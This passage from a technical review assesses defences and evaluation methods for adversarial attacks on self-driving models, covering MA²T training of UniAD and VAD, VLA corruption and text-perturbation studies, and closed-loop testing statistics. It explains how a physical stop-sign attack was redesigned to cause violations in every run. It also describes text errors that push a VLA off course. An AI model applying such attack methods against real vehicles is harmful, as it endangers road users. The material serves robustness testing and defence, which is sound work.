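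A likely reason for the better record of training against hostile cars is that a hostile car creates a new situation, and the policy can learn a correct response to it, such as braking. A pixel attack leaves the correct steering angle unchanged but makes some of the evidence for it unreliable, so the network has to learn to steer without that evidence on every drive, including drives with no attack.

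## Do the methods work on end-to-end planners and vision-language-action models?

Adversarial training has made one end-to-end planner, UniAD, more robust to attack in tests on recorded drives, but its plans on clean images got worse. The same method did little for a second planner, VAD, and some of the published results contradict each other. There is less evidence on vision-language-action models. Researchers have measured how noise, fog and garbled text affect them, but those studies do not test any training method that might help.

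### Perturbing every module

A steering network has one output and one loss, so an attack has a clear target. UniAD has five modules, for tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy prediction (which areas other road users will cover) and planning, and each has its own loss. VAD, also from 2023, does similar work but describes the scene with vectors, and its modules are less clearly separated.

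Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, adapted adversarial training to these planners and believe they were the first to do so. Their method, MA²T, fine-tunes a planner that has already had standard training:

1. Run a batch through the planner and add up the losses of all the modules.
2. Use the gradient of that total to perturb the input of every module. For tracking, this input is the camera images. For the others, it is the features that they receive from earlier modules.
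3. Repeat this for five PGD steps, keeping each perturbation within its own budget.
4. Update the planner's weights on the perturbed batch, using a weighted sum of the losses.
5. Every 100 batches, recalculate how much each module's loss counts.

For UniAD, steps 1 to 3 search for

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_5}\ \sum_{j=1}^{5} L_j(x,\delta_1,\dots,\delta_5) \qquad \text{with } \|\delta_k\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_k$$

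where the budget $\varepsilon_k$ is 0.8 for the images and 0.1 for each of the other four inputs. An attacker outside the car cannot reach those internal features. Perturbing them during training should teach the later modules to tolerate mistakes by the earlier ones.

In the toy detector with a distance output, an attack on the total loss barely changed classification, so the total loss is not obviously the right target. Zhang and colleagues compared it with aiming each perturbation at its own module's loss and with aiming all of them at the planning loss. Training against attacks on the total loss reduced planning error the most.

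The loss weights keep any one module from improving much faster than the rest. For each module, the program divides the latest loss by the one before, so a ratio near 1 means that the module has almost stopped improving. It then compares the five ratios:

$$R_j = \frac{L_j^{t-1}}{L_j^{t-2}}, \qquad \gamma_j = \exp\Big(\frac{R_j-\bar R}{\sigma_R}\Big), \qquad W_j^{\text{new}} = 0.2\,W_j^{\text{old}} + 0.8\,\frac{5\,\gamma_j}{\sum_k \gamma_k}$$

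Here $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios. If the ratios are 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, and every weight starts at 1, the new weights are 0.32, 0.45, 0.71, 1.23 and 2.29. The module that improved least then has about seven times the weight of the one that improved most.

These changes are much larger than the ones Zhang and colleagues report from training UniAD, where the planning weight rose to 1.023 and the map weight fell to 0.981. Dividing by the standard deviation spreads the weights widely even when the ratios are nearly equal, so the reported figures may be averages over many updates. The paper's explanation fits the formula above, but its algorithm listing inverts the ratio, so code copied from the listing would favour the fastest-improving module.

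Zhang and colleagues trained UniAD this way for three epochs on eight A800 GPUs. Each epoch took a day, for a total of 576 GPU-hours. If one backward pass supplies the gradients for all five perturbations, three epochs with five attack steps take about as much computation as 18 ordinary epochs, nearly as many as the 20 in UniAD's original training. Two further epochs lowered the error under PGD only from 1.72 to 1.68 metres.

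The researchers also tested which of the five perturbations matter most by training with only one or leaving one out. In both tests, perturbing the features passed from tracking to motion prediction mattered most. The researchers report 20 repeats for each of what seem to be 11 settings. A full training run for every repeat would have taken 660 days in total, so the repeats were probably attacks on the same trained models. If so, they do not show how much results vary between training runs.

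### The unit of the budget

Zhang and colleagues test the planners at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, which they describe as common practice on ImageNet, but they do not give a unit. The unit cannot be worked out from their other budgets, which are 240 for ℓ1 and 288,000 for ℓ2. A nuScenes image has 1,440,000 pixels. Multiplying that number by 0.2 gives 288,000, which is the ℓ1 calculation, and multiplying its square root by 0.2 gives 240, which is the ℓ2 calculation, so the two figures are swapped. Both also count pixels instead of the three colour values in each pixel.

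This table converts the budgets to steps on the 0 to 255 scale under three possible readings.

| Scale of the pixel values | Test budget, 0.2 | Training budget, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 51 steps | 204 steps |
| Rescaled by a standard deviation of 0.225 | 11 steps | 46 steps |
| 0 to 255 | 0.2 steps | 0.8 steps |

The first reading is almost certainly wrong. Under it, the training budget of 3.2 that the researchers also tried for the images would let an attack replace every pixel with any colour, yet the resulting planner still beat the one with standard training. The second reading is possible, but 46 steps would hide much of a road scene, and UniAD still planned fairly well on clean images after this training.

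The third reading fits UniAD's results best. Saving the image in whole numbers would erase a change of 0.2 steps, but such a change could still do harm inside the software. Xie and colleagues' mild attacks had a large effect on similar camera detectors. None of the three readings matches the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. We can therefore use the results to compare the training methods within this study, but not to judge whether a hardened UniAD would withstand 8/255.

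### Planning error on recorded drives

The test measures the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. It is an open-loop test, so a safe path that differs from the recording also counts as an error. All figures are in metres. "PGD training" is ordinary adversarial training with perturbed images. The last row uses attacks computed on the standard-trained version of the other planner.

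| Test | UniAD, standard | UniAD, PGD training | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, standard | VAD, PGD training | VAD, MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| PGD | 2.43 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.31 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| Transferred | 2.12 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 1.26 | 0.72 |

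On UniAD, MA²T gives lower error than ordinary adversarial training under every attack in the table except FGSM, and it raises clean error only about half as much. Compared with standard training, it lowers error under AutoAttack by 0.77 metres and raises clean error by 0.20 metres. At those figures, the planner trained with MA²T has the lower average error if attackers target more than about 21% of drives.

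MA²T lowers VAD's error under AutoAttack by 0.11 metres but raises its clean error by 0.35 metres, so it would lower average error only if attackers targeted more than 76% of drives. Ordinary PGD training made VAD worse in every row of the results. The paper's text reports that MA²T reduces VAD's error by 0.58 metres, but the results show no improvement over standard VAD of more than 0.11 metres under any attack.

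The VAD figures are also inconsistent with the rule that worst-case performance cannot be better than clean performance. The hardened planner has an error of 1.08 metres on clean images but 0.89 metres under PGD. An attack on the total loss might damage detection while improving the plan, which could explain a small drop in error.

That explanation is less convincing for the transferred attacks, which lowered the error by a third, to 0.72 metres. This is nearly identical to the clean error of standard VAD, so the clean figure for the hardened planner may come from a different training run or test setting. Whatever the cause, these results are poor evidence that VAD became robust.

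UniAD's figures have a similar problem. In the main test, its error under PGD was 1.72 metres. In a separate experiment with the same planner and attack settings, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the adaptive loss weights raised the error from 1.23 to 1.31 metres. An error of 1.23 metres would be lower than the planner's error without an attack.

The iterated attacks also used only five steps, and five steps were too few to show how fragile the CIFAR-10 network with excessive weight decay was. Zhang and colleagues did design three adaptive attacks that perturb the inputs of all the modules, and the most damaging one aimed every perturbation at the planned path. MA²T cut UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 metres to 2.5. An error of 2.5 metres is still enough to put a car in the next lane. These attacks also changed internal features,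 so they do not show what an attacker could do through the cameras alone. Testing that would require a longer attack that targets the plan and changes only the images.

In the reported tests, MA²T lowered UniAD's planning error by an average of 0.15 metres under natural corruptions (low contrast, frost, snow, spatter and two kinds of noise). This reduction is slightly smaller than the 0.20 metres MA²T added to the error on clean images. The steering networks, by contrast, drove worse in unfamiliar conditions after adversarial training, although unlike UniAD they were tested while driving.

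### Closed-loop scores

Zhang and colleagues then tested the planners in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic offences, so a perfect drive scores 100. The attack was a single noise pattern, computed in advance and added to every image.

| Planner | Standard, no attack | Standard, attacked | MA²T, attacked |
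|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| VAD | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |

The hardened planners were driven only under attack, so the experiment cannot show whether their error on recorded drives without an attack also makes the car drive worse. For UniAD, the attack was too weak to test a defence, since it lowered the standard planner's score by only 1.5 points. For VAD, the hardened score is given as 26.87 in the text but 35.39 elsewhere. MA²T recovered about four fifths of the lost points if 35.39 is correct, or about a tenth if 26.87 is.

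Some of the results for individual manoeuvres are odd too. Under attack, the hardened UniAD succeeded in 27.41% of emergency braking tests, nearly twice the rate of standard UniAD with no attack. Its success rate with traffic signs was also 27.41%, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

Closed-loop scores can also vary a great deal by chance, as the results of Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, illustrate. They drove two other end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, along one CARLA route of 1,130 metres while disturbing only the camera images. Both models also use lidar, which remained intact. With heavy blur, the driving scores were:

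| Blurred frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.13 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 |

Even with undamaged lidar, continuous blur made both models almost useless, and blurring about two frames a second was enough to cause collisions. Interfuser has a safety controller that limits risky actions, which may be why it performed better under occasional blur. The controller also made it drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route.

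The effects of the other two disturbances, coloured stripes and faint ghost objects, were much less regular. Severe stripes on every frame reduced Transfuser's score to 0.26. The score stayed at 100 when the stripes appeared on every fourth frame, but fell to 21.6 when they appeared on every 11th. Interfuser scored 100 with moderate stripes on every frame, higher than its score with no disturbance.

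The scoring rule may explain this, because each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. A completed route therefore scores 60 with one such collision, 36 with two and 21.6 with three. Many of the reported scores match these values exactly, so each probably comes from a single drive, in which one unlucky collision can lower the score by 40 points. MA²T's results cover more routes, but without repeated drives or error bars, a one-point gain for UniAD is very weak evidence of improvement.

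Sahu and colleagues trained a small separate network to recognise disturbed images, rather than hardening the driving models themselves. The detector compares images from three cameras and two successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per example. But they tested it on the same three disturbances they had trained it on, and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The car would also need a safe response to an alarm, such as pulling over, which they leave to future work.

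### A driver-assistance model

OpenPilot is driver-assistance software for ordinary cars. Its network, Supercombo, predicts lane lines, the distance to the vehicle ahead and a driving plan from camera images. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences against attacks on the part of the image showing the vehicle ahead. The table gives the average error in the predicted distance, in metres, under an automated version of PGD. A positive error means that the network overestimates the distance.

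| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Median blur | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| Random resizing and noise | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Image repair with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |

An error of 34 metres at close range is extremely dangerous because the car would not brake. Adversarial training removes most of this error without adding delay while driving. The diffusion model does slightly better at close range but takes one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 20 to 40 metres. The random changes replace this danger with another, because a car that badly underestimates the distance to a faraway vehicle may brake unnecessarily.

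Adversarial training probably helped Supercombo less than these results suggest. Chen and colleagues retrained the network on a fixed set of attacked frames, then tested it on other frames from the same collection. They do not describe computing new attacks against the retrained network. Their result for plain random noise supports this suspicion. Retraining on noisy frames lowered the close-range error from 34.45 to 7.43 metres, while retraining on FGSM frames lowered it only to 16.83. Training on noise barely helped against fresh attacks on MNIST, so it is unlikely to have made Supercombo robust. More likely, any retraining changes the network enough to make attacks computed for the old version less effective.

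The same adversarially trained model has an average error of −43.04 metres for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away when the only change to the images is random noise. Chen and colleagues see this as a trade-off for robustness at close range. But the figure may be a misprint, because the model's average errors at that distance are below 1.5 metres under three much stronger attacks. If it is correct, the car could mistake a vehicle 70 metres away for one 27 metres away when its camera is noisy. Large positive and negative errors can cancel out in these averages, so an average near zero doesn't mean the individual errors are small.

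Training on one kind of attack can weaken a network against another. The researchers also tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on stop signs. Its average precision under FGSM was 72.65% with ordinary training, but fell to 40.78% after training on printed-sticker attacks. OpenPilot did not drive in any of these tests, so they don't measure how often a wrong distance would have led to a crash.

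### VLAs in noise, darkness and fog

The most detailed study of a driving VLA, *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), covers image corruptions, not attacks. It tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that writes a short reason for each plan, such as keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. The model ran on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight corruptions: four levels of random noise, two of brightness and two of fog.

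The VLA's plans stayed about as close to the human driver's path on foggy or noisy images as on clean ones. On clean images, the average distance from that path was 2.00 metres over the next 6.4 seconds. Dense fog raised it to 2.09 metres and the heaviest noise to 2.30. A rule that continues straight ahead at constant speed averaged 6.32 metres.

The plans themselves changed more than these averages suggest. Under the heaviest noise, the written reason changed in 52.7% of scenes, and in 70.6% the plan moved by more than 5 metres by the researchers' measure. They consider this enough to carry a car across several lanes. However, their formula takes the square root of the summed squared shifts at all 64 points of the path. If every point moves by the same amount $d$, the result is

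$$\sqrt{64\,d^2} = 8d$$

so a value of 5 metres means a shift of only about 63 centimetres at each point. If the shift instead grows steadily from zero, it reaches about 1.1 metres at the end of the path. That could still matter next to a cyclist, but it is much less than a lane.

When the explanation changed, the plan moved by 21.8 metres on this measure, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore suggest using a changed explanation as an alarm. With faint noise, the alarm caught 79% of the large shifts and went off falsely in 4% of the other cases. With the heaviest noise, those figures were 63% and 27%. A real car has no clean copy of the image to compare with, so the alarm would need a different reference, such as the explanation from the previous frame.

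Part of the instability may come from random sampling rather than image quality. Alpamayo R1 generates its words partly at random, and the researchers fixed the random seed so that a clean image always gives the same answer. Even with a fixed seed, a tiny change in the image can change one word, and the rest of the explanation and the plan may then differ. Running clean images with several seeds would show how much the plans vary when the image stays the same.

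Generating written reasons made the model's plans more accurate in every condition, by 11.8% on average. It did not clearly make them more robust, since the error rose by 0.22 metres between clean images and the heaviest noise both with and without the reasons.

The researchers then tried six ways of cleaning up the images before passing them to the model, using various kinds of smoothing and JPEG compression. The shift in the plan was between 21 and 24 metres without these methods, and the best one reduced it by an average of 0.7 metres. None of the improvements was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

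Clean-up appeared to help where the undefended plan had shifted a lot and to do harm where it had shifted little, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose applying it only to severely degraded images. But even a useless filter could produce that pattern. If the size of the shift depends partly on chance, scenes with an unusually large or small shift will tend to have one closer to average on the next run. A test of the proposal should instead sort scenes by the amount of corruption, which is known in advance.

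### Wrong words and altered instructions

A VLA also takes in text, which image-based training does not protect. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) introduced small errors into the text given to two versions of Alpamayo, like those faulty speech recognition might produce. In closed-loop simulation, the errors pushed the car noticeably further off course in up to 72% of cases and made collisions more frequent.

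The newer version, Alpamayo 1.5, was trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. This improved its behaviour on ordinary inputs, but when the text errors did succeed, the consequences could be more dangerous. A simple rule-based filter on the text substantially reduced the problem without retraining. Changes in the reasoning and in the path were only weakly related, and sometimes the path changed a great deal while the reasoning hardly changed, which weakens the case for using explanations as an alarm.

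Rewording an instruction can greatly affect driving performance even when the meaning stays the same. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested two models that follow written directions in CARLA. On short routes, paraphrasing lowered LMDrive's driving score from 70.4 to 55.5 and BEVDriver's from 70.2 to 61.2. On longer routes, LMDrive scored higher with paraphrased instructions than with the originals, and higher still with spelling mistakes, so differences of ten points may be partly chance.

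Instructions that contradicted the planned route cut both scores on the short routes to about 37. This result is harder to interpret, because a car that follows such an instruction has followed the wrong source, and smoother functions would not help with that.

Attacks on images can also carry over between VLAs. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 54 teams tried to make driving models give wrong answers about road scenes. The final round added a second model that the teams could not inspect, and the leading entries still had high average scores across the two models. Keeping a model secret may therefore protect a VLA less than it protected small steering networks. However, the competition scored the models' answers, and a wrong answer does not necessarily change the planned path.

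### Hardening a VLA during training

None of these four studies tests a training-time defence on a driving VLA. Priyadershi and Frtunikj recommend training on more noisy and dark images and more scenes with stop signals or a vehicle ahead, but they did not try it. Alpamayo 1.5's extra training comes closest to such a test, but it was not designed to make the model robust.

Computation is probably not the main obstacle to adversarially training a driving VLA. The general vision-language model that researchers adversarially trained on a single machine is twice the size of Alpamayo R1. A driving VLA processes several camera views at once, which makes each update slower, but a company that can build such a model could still train it this way.

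How much of an image encoder's robustness would carry over to a VLA depends on how the VLA is built. In object detectors, retraining a robust backbone freely on clean images removed most of its advantage. Hamid and colleagues note that many driving models that follow written instructions keep their image encoder frozen. A robust encoder in such a model would keep its weights, but the later layers would have to learn to use its features, and they could still turn a small remaining disturbance into a large change in the path.

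## How can a robustness gain be tested in a complete driving pipeline?

A component's test scores can overstate or understate how safely the whole car drives. Some networks with small errors on recorded images drive badly, and some attacks that make a detector fail most of the time don't change the car's behaviour.

### Open-loop error and driving quality

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks with different training data, architectures, losses and regularisation. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then let it drive in CARLA and counted the trips it completed. In a town and weather absent from training, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.39 among the better half of the results, where 1 would be perfect. Of two networks with similar steering errors, one crashed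 on every trip, usually by turning at the wrong moment, and the other completed most of its trips.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included two side cameras. The side images resemble what a car sees after drifting off its path, so they test whether a network can steer back. A team that cannot yet run closed-loop tests can at least record such views.

One part of the study bears directly on regularisation. The table gives the squared steering error and the share of 25 trips completed.

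| Regularisation | Error, familiar town | Trips, familiar town | Error, new town | Trips, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0014 | 92% | 0.0092 | 8% |
| Mild dropout | 0.0010 | 84% | 0.0074 | 20% |
| High dropout | 0.0007 | 76% | 0.0166 | 4% |
| High dropout and augmentation | 0.0013 | 88% | 0.0051 | 36% |

In the new town, networks with lower errors completed more trips. In the familiar town the order was reversed, but the differences were only a few trips and may be due to chance. Augmentation with blur, noise, colour changes and masked regions seems to have helped in the new town, since high dropout alone did not help. If regularisation made no difference, a gap as large as 9 completed trips against 2 would occur about 4% of the time. Even the best network failed on nearly two thirds of its trips in the new town.

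*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared pass and fail verdicts from open-loop and closed-loop tests. Three steering networks were tested on 90 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator. A network passed the open-loop test if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two verdicts disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks.

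In nearly all the disagreements, the open-loop test missed a closed-loop failure, which is the dangerous kind of error. Across the three networks, 194 results passed the open-loop test, and 150 of those (77%) failed in closed loop. The failure rate over all 270 results was 83%, so a pass meant only a slightly lower chance of failure. In one scenario the steering error never reached one degree, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre because the small errors accumulated. Of the 76 results that failed the open-loop test, 74 also failed in closed loop. An open-loop test can therefore save simulation time by rejecting bad models, but passing it is not evidence of safe driving.

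### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied the opposite case. They printed stop signs carrying published attack patterns, put them beside a real road, and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. From the films they measured how often a detector missed the sign at each distance. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign at those rates. The rest of the pipeline was a standard tracker, a lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo system and ordinary controllers.

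Across the five combinations of attack and detector, the detector missed the stop sign in an average of 5% to 71% of frames, but the car never ran the sign. These averages count every distance equally, including distances at which a miss does no harm. This is clearest for YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour, where the car needs about 20 metres to stop.

| Attack | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m | Average, 4–45 m | Signs run |
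|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 11.8% | 51.6% | 96.1% | 41.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Redesigned | 47.2% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 62.3% | 10 of 10 |

The original attack worked well only while the sign was far away, so the car still detected it in time. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attack for the distances at which the car has to decide to brake. The attack's average success rate rose by about half, and the violation rate went from zero to 100%.

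The 71% success rate, the highest of the five, is also misleading because it includes failures that the detector, YOLOv2, had without the attack. YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign from beyond 20 metres. By the same average, it missed the unaltered sign in 66% of frames, so the attack added only about five percentage points. A team that reported only the attacked figure would wrongly attribute all the misses to the attack.

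The result also depends on how hard the car can brake. In a further test of the original attack at 35 miles per hour, the car never ran the stop sign when it could brake at 6 metres per second squared. When it braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open driving system. The gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres, which is within the range where the attack works. The stop sign results do not show that component attacks are generally harmless. A published attack on pedestrian detection caused collisions in about 47% of runs without any redesign.

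### How later modules absorb or enlarge an error

A tracker starts following an object after the detector has found it in $H$ frames in a row, and drops it after $R$ misses in a row. Apollo sets $H$ to 4 and $R$ to 6. If an attack makes the detector miss 60% of frames independently, the probability that it misses all of any given six frames is $0.6^6$, or about 5%. At a miss rate of 98%, the probability is 89%. The tracker therefore removes almost all of the effect of a moderately successful attack, but hardly any of the effect of a very successful one. Wang and colleagues' simulation deleted detections independently within each range of distances, so it may understate how often a real sticker defeats the tracker.

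The same memory can prolong an error. One research tracker that Wang and colleagues tested keeps an object for 40 frames after it was last detected. At 20 frames per second, an object falsely detected for a fifth of a second could stay in the car's model of the scene for another two seconds. If the car braked at 6 metres per second squared for those two seconds, it would slow by 43 kilometres per hour in traffic.

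Sensor fusion can work either way too. Suppose the camera estimate of the distance to a lorry is 40 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres, and the lidar estimate is 30 metres, with a typical error of half a metre. Standard fusion weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error:

$$\frac{40/2^2 + 30/0.5^2}{1/2^2 + 1/0.5^2} = 30.6 \text{ metres}$$

The lidar almost cancels the camera's error. Weighting the two sensors equally would give 35 metres. A rule that accepts only objects confirmed by both sensors could discard a pedestrian whom the lidar had correctly detected. Networks that learn their own fusion may rely on the camera more than their designers expect, as Transfuser and Interfuser did under continuous blur.

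Some perception errors make no difference to planning because the car should take the same action either way. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires the car to stop. But planners also have thresholds, so a small error can change what the car does. If a detector misplaces a parked car by 30 centimetres, the error may have no effect on a wide road but cause hard braking on a narrow one, where the misplaced bounding box overlaps the planned path.

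### A test procedure

These results suggest testing in the following order, so that inexpensive tests can reject a bad model before the expensive ones begin:

1. Fix the threat and the operating conditions.
2. Attack the hardened component with full knowledge of its defence.
3. Check that its error under attack is not below its clean error.
4. Attack the planned path.
5. Let the standard and hardened models drive in simulation, with and without perturbations.
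6. Repeat the important tests on the compiled and quantised model, using the car's own computer.
7. Confirm the main results on a closed track.

The operating conditions come from the system's operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which its makers designed it. The team should define the threat just as precisely, for example as "a printed patch of up to one square metre on the back of a lorry, in daylight, at 30 to 60 kilometres per hour" or "a change of up to 4 steps per pixel value, on the 0 to 255 scale, in every frame from every camera". A budget of 0.2 with no unit, as in the tests of MA²T, is too vague to test. The team also has to decide what the attacker knows. Deng and colleagues point out that an attacker who jams or spoofs a sensor has to know the sensor's hardware but needs no details of the neural networks. The team should write all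 this down before seeing any results, because it is easy to find a budget afterwards at which the new method looks good.

An adaptive attack computes new perturbations for the hardened weights and must include every part of the defence, such as image filters, random resizing or a separate alarm network. Engineers should increase the number of steps until the score stops falling, use several random starts, and add an attack that does not need gradients. They should also try perturbations computed on the standard model. If these do more damage than perturbations computed on the hardened model, the adaptive attack is failing. If performance does not collapse when the perturbation budget is large enough to erase the scene, the attack code is probably broken.

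For any one frame, the worst error under attack cannot be smaller than the clean error, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Test software can guarantee this by keeping the unchanged image as one of the candidates. If the average error is still lower under attack, this suggests a mistake, or an attack that maximises something other than the reported error, as may have happened in MA²T's tests of VAD. In Wang and colleagues' films of a physical attack, YOLOv2 found the attacked stop sign in 76.2% of frames from 10 to 15 metres away and the ordinary one in 71.3%, so the printed pattern did not reduce detection at that distance.

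In closed-loop tests, the check applies only to averages over many drives, because a perturbation can make a car avoid an accident by luck. For example, on the single route that Sahu and colleagues tested, Interfuser scored higher than it did with clean images in three of the nine tests with coloured stripes.

### Attacking the plan

An attack on the planning outcome needs an objective that measures danger. Suppose a cyclist is 1.5 metres to the right of the planned path. One attack shifts the path 2 metres to the left into an empty lane, and another shifts it 1.2 metres to the right. Distance from the recorded path makes the first look worse, but the second leaves only 30 centimetres of space. A better objective is to minimise the smallest gap between the car and anyone else:

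$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \min_{t,\,k}\ \big\|p_t(x+\delta) - o_{k,t}\big\|_2$$

Here $p_t$ is the car's planned position at time $t$, and $o_{k,t}$ is the position of road user $k$ at that time. The perturbation δ changes only what an attacker could reach, usually the camera images. Some steps in trackers and rule-based planners have no useful gradient, so engineers may have to replace them with smooth approximations during the attack or search for δ by trial and error.

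Wang and colleagues' redesign shows how knowledge of the vehicle helps. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ has a width of $s = Lf/D$ in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If the car approaches at speed $v$ and the camera takes $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames per unit of image width is

$$\frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

The sign therefore appears about 30 pixels wide in about 11 times as many frames as it appears about 100 pixels wide. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally. The redesigned attack sampled each size $s$ in proportion to $1/s^2$, and only at distances between the car's braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can detect the sign. With YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour, the sampling change alone caused violations in 30% of runs, and the distance limits alone caused them in 40%. Together, the two changes caused violations in every run.

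### The four comparisons

Closed-loop tests need both models, each with and without perturbations. The crash rates in this example are invented:

| | No perturbation | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 2% | 30% |
| Hardened model | 3% | 12% |

Hardening raises the crash rate by 1 percentage point on ordinary drives and lowers it by 18 points under attack. If a share $q$ of drives is under attack, the hardened model crashes less often overall when $18q > 1 - q$, or when $q$ is above about 5%. Calculating this threshold requires the crash rates of both the original and hardened models, each with and without an attack. Lechner's driving tests did not include perturbed inputs, and the CARLA tests of MA²T did not include the hardened model on clean images.

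The standard and hardened models should drive the same routes with the same starting positions, traffic and weather. The attack has to be equally strong against both, so it should use the same budget and number of steps but compute the perturbations separately for each. Images prepared against the standard model would make the hardened one look more robust than it is. If the hardened model had extra training, a third model should get the same amount of extra training without attacks, to separate the effect of hardening from that of longer training.

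The routes should include a town and weather conditions that were absent from both models' training data, as Codevilla and colleagues' routes did. Each route should also be scored separately, because a good average over sunny and foggy drives can hide the fact that the hardened model no longer drives well in fog.

Computing new attacks during a drive is slow but possible in a simulator. Sahu and colleagues ran the CARLA simulator in a mode that waits for the driving model to respond before advancing by a twentieth of a second. A one-minute drive has 1,200 of these time steps, so computing a 20-step PGD attack at each one takes 24,000 forward and backward passes. A universal perturbation or a printed patch needs far less computation because it is computed once in advance. The waiting mode also hides any delay in the driving model's response, so delay can only be tested on the real computer.

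### How many drives are enough?

If a model crashes with probability $p$ on each independent drive, it completes $n$ drives without a crash with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest crash rate still compatible with no crashes, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 0.05:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Drives without a crash | Highest compatible crash rate |
|---|---|
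| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Wang and colleagues' ten runs without a violation at a given speed are thus compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%.

Comparing two models takes more drives than most studies use. Suppose the standard model crashes on 10% of perturbed drives and the hardened one on 5%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent drives per model is

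$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1375}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

Testing all four combinations of model and perturbation would take about 1,700 drives for each kind of weather. Harm on clean drives is usually harder to detect because the rates are lower. Distinguishing a rate of 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 drives per model.

Matched routes can reduce these numbers. When both models crash on a route, or neither does, that route provides no information about which is better. What counts is the share $d$ of routes on which exactly one of them crashes. With a difference of Δ between the crash rates, the number of matched routes is roughly

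$$n \approx \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\Delta^2}\big)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the two models' crashes are unrelated, crash rates of 10% and 5% give $d = 14\%$, and the team needs about 440 routes, as many as it would without matching. If the hardened model crashes mostly on routes where the standard model also crashes, $d$ might be 7%, and about 220 routes are enough. Engineers can check how repeatable the simulator is by driving the same model twice on every route. If the outcomes often differ, matching will help less.

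Repeating a few routes many times gives much less information than driving new ones, because drives on the same route tend to end the same way. If the correlation between outcomes on the same route is 0.3, ten drives on each of 43 routes give as much information as $430/(1 + 9 \times 0.3)$, or about 116, independent drives.

Training seeds matter for a similar reason. A test of one hardened network cannot show whether the training method is good or the seed was lucky. Suppose the crash rate averages 10% across training runs, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 430 drives on a single network, the standard error of the method's crash rate is about 4.3 points. Splitting the same drives among five networks trained with different seeds lowers it to 2.3 points. Extra drives on one network barely help, since they only reduce the smaller source of error. The team also needs a separate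 test of the specific network that goes into the car.

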